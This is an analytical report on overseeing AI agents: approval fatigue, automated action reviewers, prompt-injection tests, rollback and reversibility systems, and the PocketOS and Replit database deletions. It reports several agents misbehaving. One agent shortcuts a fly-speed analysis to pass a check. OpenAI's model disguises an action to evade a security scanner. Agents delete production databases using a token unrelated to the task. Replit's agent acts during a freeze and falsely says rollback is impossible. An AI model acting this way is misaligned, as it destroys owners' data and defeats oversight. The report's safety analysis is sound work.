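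Real calls are not independent, because irreversible ones cluster in certain jobs. An agent that answers customers may send dozens of emails, while one that edits code may do nothing irreversible all day. Tasks of 100 calls would contain 0.8 irreversible calls on average. The share of tasks with at least one could be anywhere from 0.8%, if the irreversible calls filled whole tasks, to 80%, if no task had more than one. Anthropic could not narrow this range for the API because it could not group the calls into tasks.

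Sampling by calls also gives long jobs more weight than short ones. For example, if one job makes 199 reversible code edits and another sends a single email, only 0.5% of the calls are irreversible, but half the jobs contain an irreversible call.

The figures for human involvement have errors in both directions. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. However, a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

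### Why a person in the loop may miss the failure

Even if we knew exactly how many people were involved, we would not know how much they notice. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a supervisor must know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. They find that companies mostly provide ways to intervene, in the form of pause buttons and approval requests, and neglect supervisors' knowledge of the system and their view of its actions. Wiener's point about the ataxic patient is similar.

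More information alone does not solve the problem. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

A supervisor who checks only an agent's result can miss a faulty method, as fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory showed. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only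 when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

The same laboratory used a quicker check in another task, where an agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted both and could see at a glance whether the data made sense. But if the agent moved data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one, every label could shift by a frame while the plot still looked right. A quick check like this works for the failures its designer had in mind. These cases all come from one laboratory's benchmark tasks, so they show how oversight fails but not how often.

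In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers. The person they act for, the principal, monitors them because they know things she doesn't. Her monitoring is never complete, even with humans, since she often hired them for skills she lacks. Kolt expects AI agents to be harder to monitor because they work too fast for people to follow, may take actions nobody would anticipate, and may do jobs whose quality is difficult to judge, such as running an online shop. Relying heavily on people to check them also defeats much of the purpose of using them.

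Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent or penalise them. Human agents can be penalised for what monitoring finds, and that prospect deters misconduct. An employee who knows that her manager inspects one job in ten has a reason to do all ten properly. AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so Kolt doubts that fines or imprisonment would deter them. If he is right, inspecting one in ten of an AI agent's jobs may do little to improve the other nine, except through what the owner learns about the agent. In the simple model, monitoring a person can lower p as well as raise q, but monitoring an AI agent may only raise q.

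### Habitual approval

Approving every action should in principle avoid the problem of timing, but it works only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. This is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. People seem to think harder about a strategy than about the many steps that follow. Dhanorkar and Passi's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, likewise reports that much of the developers' supervision happened early, when they set limits on the agent and planned the work with it.

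Anthropic also ran a direct test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than people at their usual work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within the same setting is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

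*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

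Reading a request may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a request to run a script called "setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small study of everyday AI use, found that people's oversight often lapsed without their noticing, so supervisors' own estimates of q may also be unreliable.

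Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the assigned task. One group approved or blocked each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The published figures imply that the first group blocked roughly 60% of the excessive actions, the second 54% and the third 40%. These participants were far more alert than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because 18 requests are too few to wear anyone down, or because the excessive actions were easier to recognise.

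The rule-writers did worst because they put off most decisions. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. The agent then had to ask them about most of the excessive actions, and they usually agreed. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

### Automated review of actions

One response to habitual approval is to have another AI model review the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without review, since programmers can inspect and undo the edits. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. It quickly decides whether to allow or block each one, then reasons more carefully about any it would block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not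 the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The last figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

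In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The agent may have misread the request in the same way. Kolt warns that AI monitors are vulnerable to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that people may trust agents more because of the monitors.

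Automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's testers, far more than the testers themselves blocked. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous ones, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

We can use the simple model to calculate the value of this difference. We again assume that a job is worth 10 and a harmful action would do 1,000 in damage, and we ignore any loss from the check itself. A blocked action does no harm, so r is 1.

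| Check before each action | Harmful actions blocked | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | about 1.1% |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | about 1.2% |
| Automated review, real cases of overreach | 83% | about 5.9% |
| Automated review, the testers' dangerous commands | 89% | about 9.1% |

An owner who approves an agent's actions without paying attention needs almost as accurate a forecast as one with no safeguards. Automated review lets her be several times less certain about what the agent will do. Because the review happens before the action, it can help even when the action is irreversible and backups are no use. It also weakens Kolt's objection that monitoring does not prevent harm.

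The gain shrinks if a blocked agent keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three attempts at a harmful action would succeed 43% of the time. OpenAI's long-horizon model persisted in this way when it disguised an action to get past a security scanner. Anthropic instructs Claude to respond to a block by looking for a safer approach, not by working around it. Anthropic also returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

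Tests with deliberate attacks give mixed support for automated review. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In a separate evaluation, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with automated review. The attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so if the scenario largely determines the outcome, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4%, not 0.4%. The attacks also succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models without a reviewer, so the test is stronger evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the review stops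 them.

Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is harder to interpret because users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Other developers have published less. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar reviewer for Cursor, a coding tool. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and only about 7% of conversations lead to an interruption. They don't give a miss rate, so a customer cannot tell whether interruptions are rare because the agent seldom does anything dangerous or because the reviewer misses dangerous actions.

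Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A designer could extend this advice by letting the automated reviewer handle routine actions and sending every irreversible one to a person. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible, a task of 100 calls would produce less than one request on average, instead of 100. But fewer requests might not make people more careful. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules saw about 11 requests instead of 18, and they approved more of the excessive actions than people who decided on every action.

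## Systems that undo agent actions, and how to tell which can be undone

Suppose a customer complains to the mail-order firm about a broken lamp, and an agent handles the complaint. It edits his file, issues a refund and sends him an email. The next day, the owner discovers three mistakes. The agent overwrote the customer's delivery address, refunded £400 instead of £40, and attached to the email another person's order, with her home address.

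The owner can restore the file from last night's copy. If nobody used the wrong address in the meantime, no harm remains. She cannot undo the refund this way, because the money is now in the customer's bank account. She can ask him to return £360. This is compensation, because the firm gets most of its money back but loses an hour's work and perhaps some goodwill. The email is irreversible because the customer has already seen the address, even if he agrees to delete the message.

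*Revisable by Design* lists a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Whether that works depends on the email's content. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of a stranger's address. *Can You Undo It?* puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in its least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

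The owner could also reset the agent. An agent works from its context, the text that holds its instructions, its earlier steps and their results. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes this context, which developers can always roll back by cutting the text short, from the state of the world, which they can roll back only in part. If the owner cuts the context back to the moment before the refund, the money has still gone, but the agent has no record of the payment and may pay the customer again. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describe attacks that use a careless reset to make an agent repeat a completed action or regain a permission that should have lapsed. One defence, ACRFence, keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and checks it before the agent retries anything.

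### Checkpoints for files and context

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that rolls back an agent's context and its files together. The software sits between the agent and its tools and records a checkpoint of the context and the files in the agent's working folder each time the model makes a decision. The agent gets two extra tools, one that lists earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each, and one that returns to the checkpoint the agent picks.

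Before returning to a checkpoint, the agent has to write a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. AgentRewind then stops the run, reverses file edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones. It cuts the context back to the checkpoint and adds the note. It copies the earlier steps from its log without executing them again, so it does not resend an email sent before the checkpoint. It cannot recall an email sent after the checkpoint, because it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. It also does not revert some files in the folder, including those that hold secrets.

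Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments they had adapted from existing benchmarks. Each assignment had five to 12 requirements, and a program checked them in order. After a failed submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had missed first. A run ended in failure if the first missed requirement was the same in five consecutive submissions. The table gives the share of assignments completed, averaged over three runs.

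| What the agent does after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Starts again from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continues, while a second model screens every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Can return to a checkpoint (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The team also disabled parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and found that a partial rollback can be worse than none. When the software rolled back GPT-5.4's context but not its files, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% without any rollback. The agent was working from a description of the folder that no longer matched its contents.

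One assignment shows why exact restoration can matter. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images without changing six deliberately damaged test files, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. An agent without checkpoints made new damaged files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents differed from the originals, so the agent failed the assignment. With AgentRewind, the agent recovered the original files, kept its repairs and reran the program with the right setting. Restarting the assignment also restored the originals, but it discarded the repairs each time, and all 26 attempts failed.

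These results are better evidence about recovery than about detection, because a checking program alerted the agent whenever its work was wrong. That made q, the chance of noticing a failure in time, close to 1. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to detect stalled work. The mail-order firm has no program that would flag a £400 refund. The agent also decides whether to go back, so AgentRewind offers little protection against an agent that is hiding what it has done.

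The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. When the agent started from 50 failed attempts, it completed 30% of the tasks if it could rewind and 8% if it could not, so most of these runs still failed even with checkpoints. All these figures measure task completion, and nobody has shown how much harm the rollbacks would have prevented.

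### Compensating actions and STRATUS

If an agent issues a refund, restoring a folder won't recover the money, so the owner needs another action to offset the refund. Database engineers have prepared such actions in advance since 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed "sagas", which are long transactions split into steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

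Suppose the agent reserves a replacement lamp, books a courier and then fails to charge the customer for postage. It should cancel the courier before it releases the lamp. If it released the lamp first, someone else might buy it and the courier would arrive with nothing to collect.

SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to teams of AI agents. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, saves checkpoints as the work proceeds, and runs the compensations in reverse order if something fails. Separate agents validate the work. Ding and colleagues point out that the approach assumes that a suitable compensation exists and that the system can reconstruct the earlier state. Both assumptions fail for the leaked address. Because SagaLLM plans its compensations before the work starts, they cover only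 the failures its language model predicted. A planned compensation can also fail, for example if the customer has already spent the £400.

STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, uses several agents to repair faults in cloud computing systems. It groups repairs into transactions of limited size and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. At the end of a transaction, STRATUS keeps the changes unless the fault is more severe than it was before the repair. If it is, the undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

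For example, a shop's website might be failing on 8% of requests. The repair agent moves visitors to other servers and changes a memory setting. If failures rise to 12%, the undo agent restores the setting and moves the visitors back. The system doesn't need an accurate forecast of whether the repair will work, because a bad repair lasts only until the end of its transaction. But the customers whose requests failed in the meantime still had a bad experience.

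The designer has to forecast which harms the severity measure will detect. If the new memory setting fixed the errors but stopped the shop from recording its orders, a measure based on failed requests would improve, and STRATUS would keep the change even though the undo agent could easily have reversed it.

### Earlier work in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards and penalties, worked on undoing actions before language-model agents existed. Leave No Trace (2017) trained agents to return to their starting state and used this ability to keep them out of states they could not reliably leave. Relative reachability (2018) penalised an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. For instance, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

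In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) combined an estimate of how reversible each move is with a rollback. They tested this in two small simulated worlds. In Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a grid of 48 squares and loses 100 points if it steps off a cliff. In Taxi, which has 500 possible states, it collects and delivers a passenger. Falls from the cliff dropped by 99.8%, from 2.2 to 0.004 per episode, and illegal pick-ups and drop-offs in Taxi fell by 99.9%.

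Rollback in these experiments was perfect and carried no penalty. When a move turned out badly, the program left the agent in its previous state. The published averages add up, to within rounding, only if undone moves lost no points. The estimate of reversibility did not improve scores. Rollback alone scored slightly better than the full method, and the estimate without rollback scored slightly worse than ordinary learning. An agent that can undo every mistake without penalty does not need to predict which actions are reversible, but an agent outside a simulator does, because some of its mistakes will be permanent.

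### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026, sorts the actions of current agents into five classes. The table illustrates them with examples from the mail-order firm.

| Class | What someone can recover | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
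| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Book a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | The earlier state, but only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change who can log in to an account |
| R4, irreversible | Neither the earlier state nor an adequate substitute | Never act alone | Send a home address to a stranger |

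An agent's action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action can already restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, if an agent enters the wrong delivery address in a file, the file's owner can undo the change exactly if she has a backup, can edit the file herself and catches the mistake before the courier receives the address. She might find the old address in a log of the agent's changes, but the log would not give her permission to edit the file.

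The class of an action can depend on the details of the call. A database command that starts with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. The software therefore classifies each tool by its broadest effect and assigns a lower class only to narrow forms of the call listed in its rules. It treats unknown tools as R4. The owner can move some actions to R1 by having the system save a copy first. If the system cannot confirm that the copy exists, the action returns to its original class. The copy has to come first because an agent can delete data in seconds, as one did at PocketOS, and nobody can back up the data after that. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

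Waghmare and Sufi, who wrote the preprint, applied these classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 62.1% of the tools R0 and 21.5% R4. Among the 203 tools that change something, more than half were R4. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its agents' calls were irreversible, because an agent may have access to a tool but rarely use it.

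The labels are drafts, and a review casts doubt on those in the middle classes. The study sampled 150 tools from all five classes, including every tool labelled R1 or R2, and a reviewer rated 148 of them. The reviewer agreed with the draft label for only 75 tools, rating 67 less reversible and six more reversible. The ratings matched the labels for 58 of the 68 tools in the two extreme classes, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, one kept that label and the reviewer moved the other 30 to a less reversible class. An owner who trusted the draft labels might therefore expect an exact restoration but have to pay for a substitute or recover nothing.

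The overall match of 51% understates the agreement because the sample contained so many tools from the disputed classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the figure to about 74%. However, the review does not establish which ratings were correct. The reviewer, Sufi, was one of the two authors and accepted 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. At least one proposal wrongly classed a browser search tool as harmless, overlooking an option to write the results to a file. Many disagreements came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change before anyone reversed it.

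Developers' descriptions of their tools don't reliably show which actions can be undone. The Model Context Protocol lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no mark for actions that can be compensated for. Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their draft registry labels for 481 tools and found differences in 118. For 20 tools, the registry labels would require approval but the developers' marks would not. Developers had marked ten of these 20 as read-only, while the registry labelled them irreversible.

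### Would the classes stop an attack?

To test the classes on agent behaviour, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks of simulated tasks, such as banking, travel and customer service. In 949 of the runs, the testers had hidden malicious instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

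A simple rule that made an agent ask for approval before every action that changed something would have paused 18 of the 29 harmful actions. The guard based on the five classes would have paused all 29. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard treats any later call in that session that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This lets it catch two actions that are harmless separately but leak information together, such as reading customer records and then writing to a folder that suppliers can see.

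The guard paused 11 more harmful actions than the simple rule only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible disclosure. It does this because an agent can leak a secret by requesting a web address that contains it. If the guard had treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, it would have paused 18 harmful actions, the same number as the simple rule. The result is therefore evidence for watching web requests, but it is little evidence about the value of the other distinctions between classes.

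The guard did not reduce the burden on users either. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Saving copies of files before changing them would have removed only one of those requests. Pausing for approval prevents harm only if the user refuses. If users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would have stopped about four of the 29 actions.

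### Undoing a mistake after someone else has worked on it

Restoring a copy made before the agent acted, even a complete one, can undo later changes that should be kept. Suppose the agent rewrites the returns policy in the firm's catalogue on Monday, and a colleague corrects a price in the same file on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the owner notices the agent's mistake and restores Monday morning's copy. This brings back the old returns policy but also undoes the price correction.

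*Can You Undo It?* reports tests of this problem using three recovery methods on four versions of a text file. The first method restored the whole file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes. Each result in the table held for all four versions.

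| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague changed another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague changed the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

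Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person fixes it. Even the best of the three methods therefore needs human help when the agent and the colleague have changed the same line.

Database tests showed that this damage can be hard to notice. After an agent had created a table and a colleague had added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also removed the colleague's row. A check that compared the database before and after would have reported a perfect recovery. When an agent had altered an existing row, the undo command avoided a similar loss by restoring the old value only if the agent's value was still there. If someone had changed the row since, the command did nothing.

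Other tests found hidden conditions in undo commands that usually work. Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, has a standard command for undoing a commit, or saved set of changes. It worked for ordinary commits but lost some information when the programmer had been in the middle of merging two versions. If a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. After a browser tab was closed, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text entered in a simple form, but Safari lost it. All three lost text entered in a richer editor.

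These tests show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery and used artificial data. They also made all the changes one after another, whereas in a busy office a colleague may be editing the file while someone else restores it.

Restoring a backup can also erase work that colleagues did after the agent's mistake, a cost that the simple model in the first section left out. In that model, r, the share of the loss that someone can undo, stayed at 0.98 as long as the owner acted within the recovery window. Suppose instead that the mistake would cost £1,000 and that each day of delay adds £50 of colleagues' work that a full restoration would erase. After three days, restoring the backup destroys £150 of work, so r falls to 0.83. With the same monitoring as before, the tolerable failure rate drops from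 about 13% to 4.3%. Quick detection is therefore valuable even when the backup will last for months.

### POLAR: working out the undo before acting

Kang and colleagues object that systems such as SagaLLM and STRATUS let people inspect the full recovery path only after the agent has acted. Their own system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough.

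A person prepares POLAR by writing down how each tool's effects relate to those of other tools. One tool may exactly reverse another, reverse it under certain conditions, or compensate for it at a loss. An action may also use something up for good or have an effect outside the system. When the agent proposes a series of calls, POLAR starts with the last and searches backwards for a way to undo each one. It checks any conditions against the current database, then gives each step a score φ between 0 and 1. For a compensation, the score is

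φ = w × (1 − loss)

Here w is the author's confidence in the entry. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855. An irreversible step scores zero. The series receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. For the customer with the broken lamp, the email alone would reduce the series' score to zero, no matter how easily the owner could restore his file.

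Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each model attempted 50 tasks three times in each setting. POLAR raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, it lowered the scores of five models, one of them from 0.455 to 0.213. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method, which the team built for comparison, raised scores in seven of the 18 combinations.

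The shop's results show a problem with treating reversibility as a measure of safety. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returns and exchanges, which it classed as having effects outside the system. Customers had often asked for these actions, and blocking an irreversible action that the user wants protects nobody.

The airline results do not show that searching for a way to undo actions helped. In another test, the team removed every entry except those for exact inverses. The airline's tools had no such entries, so POLAR blocked nearly every action that would have changed anything. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Perhaps the weaker models did better only because they made fewer changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a benefit beyond blanket refusal, and their scores measure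 completed tasks, not harm prevented.

POLAR's search is automatic, but it depends on a person's judgements about each tool. If that person records that cancelling a booking reverses it but forgets that the booking also sends a message to an outsider, POLAR may approve an irreversible action. The results also depend on the chosen numbers. In one set of recorded airline decisions, POLAR found an acceptable way back for 37% at a threshold of 0.80 but only 18% at 0.85. POLAR never carries out the recovery it finds, so it cannot detect that an undo command fails. *Can You Undo It?* suggests that designers could combine POLAR's search with the five classes, but nobody has tested the combination.

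### Reversibility as a forecast

An owner who relies on undo is making a forecast about her own systems. She is predicting that the backup will be complete, that she will still have permission to restore it, that no outsider will have seen or used the changed data, and that she can remove the agent's mistake without destroying someone else's work. A label such as "restorable" summarises this forecast and may be out of date by the time she needs to undo something.

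Published research contains little evidence about how often recovery works. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. They found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it required.

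The survey is not a complete census, but it included a specific search for work on rollback, so it probably did not miss a large body of it. If anything, the figure of 27 is high, because it combines three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and reversing effects in the outside world. The last is the rarest. The count covers only publications, and a firm may have excellent backups that nobody has written about.

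The owner can gather some of the missing evidence by rehearsing recovery. She can delete a dummy account, ask a colleague to edit a related record, and check whether she can restore the account without losing the edit. Unlike some agents, a backup does not work better when someone is testing it. If 30 independent rehearsals all succeed, she can be 95% confident that recovery fails less than about 10% of the time under the conditions rehearsed. A programmer's rehearsals would have revealed Git's problem with unfinished merges only if one of them had included an unfinished merge.

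## Damage done in seconds or minutes: PocketOS, Replit and Knight Capital

An agent can finish a harmful action before anyone can read an alert about it. People can then recover only if they discover the harm and respond before it becomes permanent. When AI agents deleted the databases of two businesses, the owners had more time to respond than they believed. Knight Capital, a stockbroker, had almost no time to respond when its trading software malfunctioned in 2012.

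### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup where programmers test changes. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

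The agent came across a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that proves a program has permission to act, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent one request, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers were using.

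Crane blames Railway for the token's powers, saying that all its tokens had full access and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that customers could easily end up with a broader token than they needed. On either account, Crane had wrongly forecast what the agent could do with the files in its reach. He could have tested this by trying to delete an empty volume with the token.

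### How much data came back

Crane discovered the deletion quickly and contacted Railway within ten minutes. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest copy he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

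On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of the two men making contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case it loses a data centre, and that the agent's request had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

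Techzine nevertheless reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. That matches what Crane wrote on Saturday, before the recovery. The later accounts are better evidence because the customer and the supplier agree, even though they had just been arguing in public. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". That caution is reasonable because, although Crane confirmed the recovery, the explicit claim that he got everything back comes from Railway, which had a commercial interest in saying so.

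The restoration took half an hour, but PocketOS waited about two days for it. Crane later said that Cooper acted as soon as he found out, but that is hard to reconcile with Crane's earlier post, which quotes a reply from Cooper to Crane's first messages. Crane could not restore the offsite copy himself, so his quick discovery was of little use until someone at Railway who could restore it took up the problem.

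Another Railway customer may not have recovered their data. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume through the same API request, and asked for help. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Yet Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps offsite copies whether or not a customer has set up backups. Either those copies could not have helped here, or the employee was wrong about what Railway could restore.

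### The agent's "confession"

Crane then asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane published the reply as a written confession, and many news reports also called it a confession.

A language model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation so far. This conversation included the deletion and a request to explain it, so an apology listing broken rules was likely whatever had caused the agent's behaviour. Crane confirms that the rules cited in the reply are consistent with Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules, and he knew that he had not asked for a deletion. But he had no such way to check the agent's claim that it had guessed. Any reasoning the agent wrote before it sent the deletion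 request would be better evidence, though still not conclusive.

The right fix depends on why the agent deleted the volume. If it mistook a production volume for a staging one, clearer labels might prevent a repeat. If it would have deleted the volume even knowing it was in production, labels would not help and PocketOS would need to restrict the agent's permissions. The confession supports the first explanation, but an owner who relied on it would be basing her next forecast on the agent's unverified account of itself.

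### Replit: a reversible deletion that looked permanent

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a production database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing, and then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that a rollback was supposedly impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. He later found that the rollback worked.

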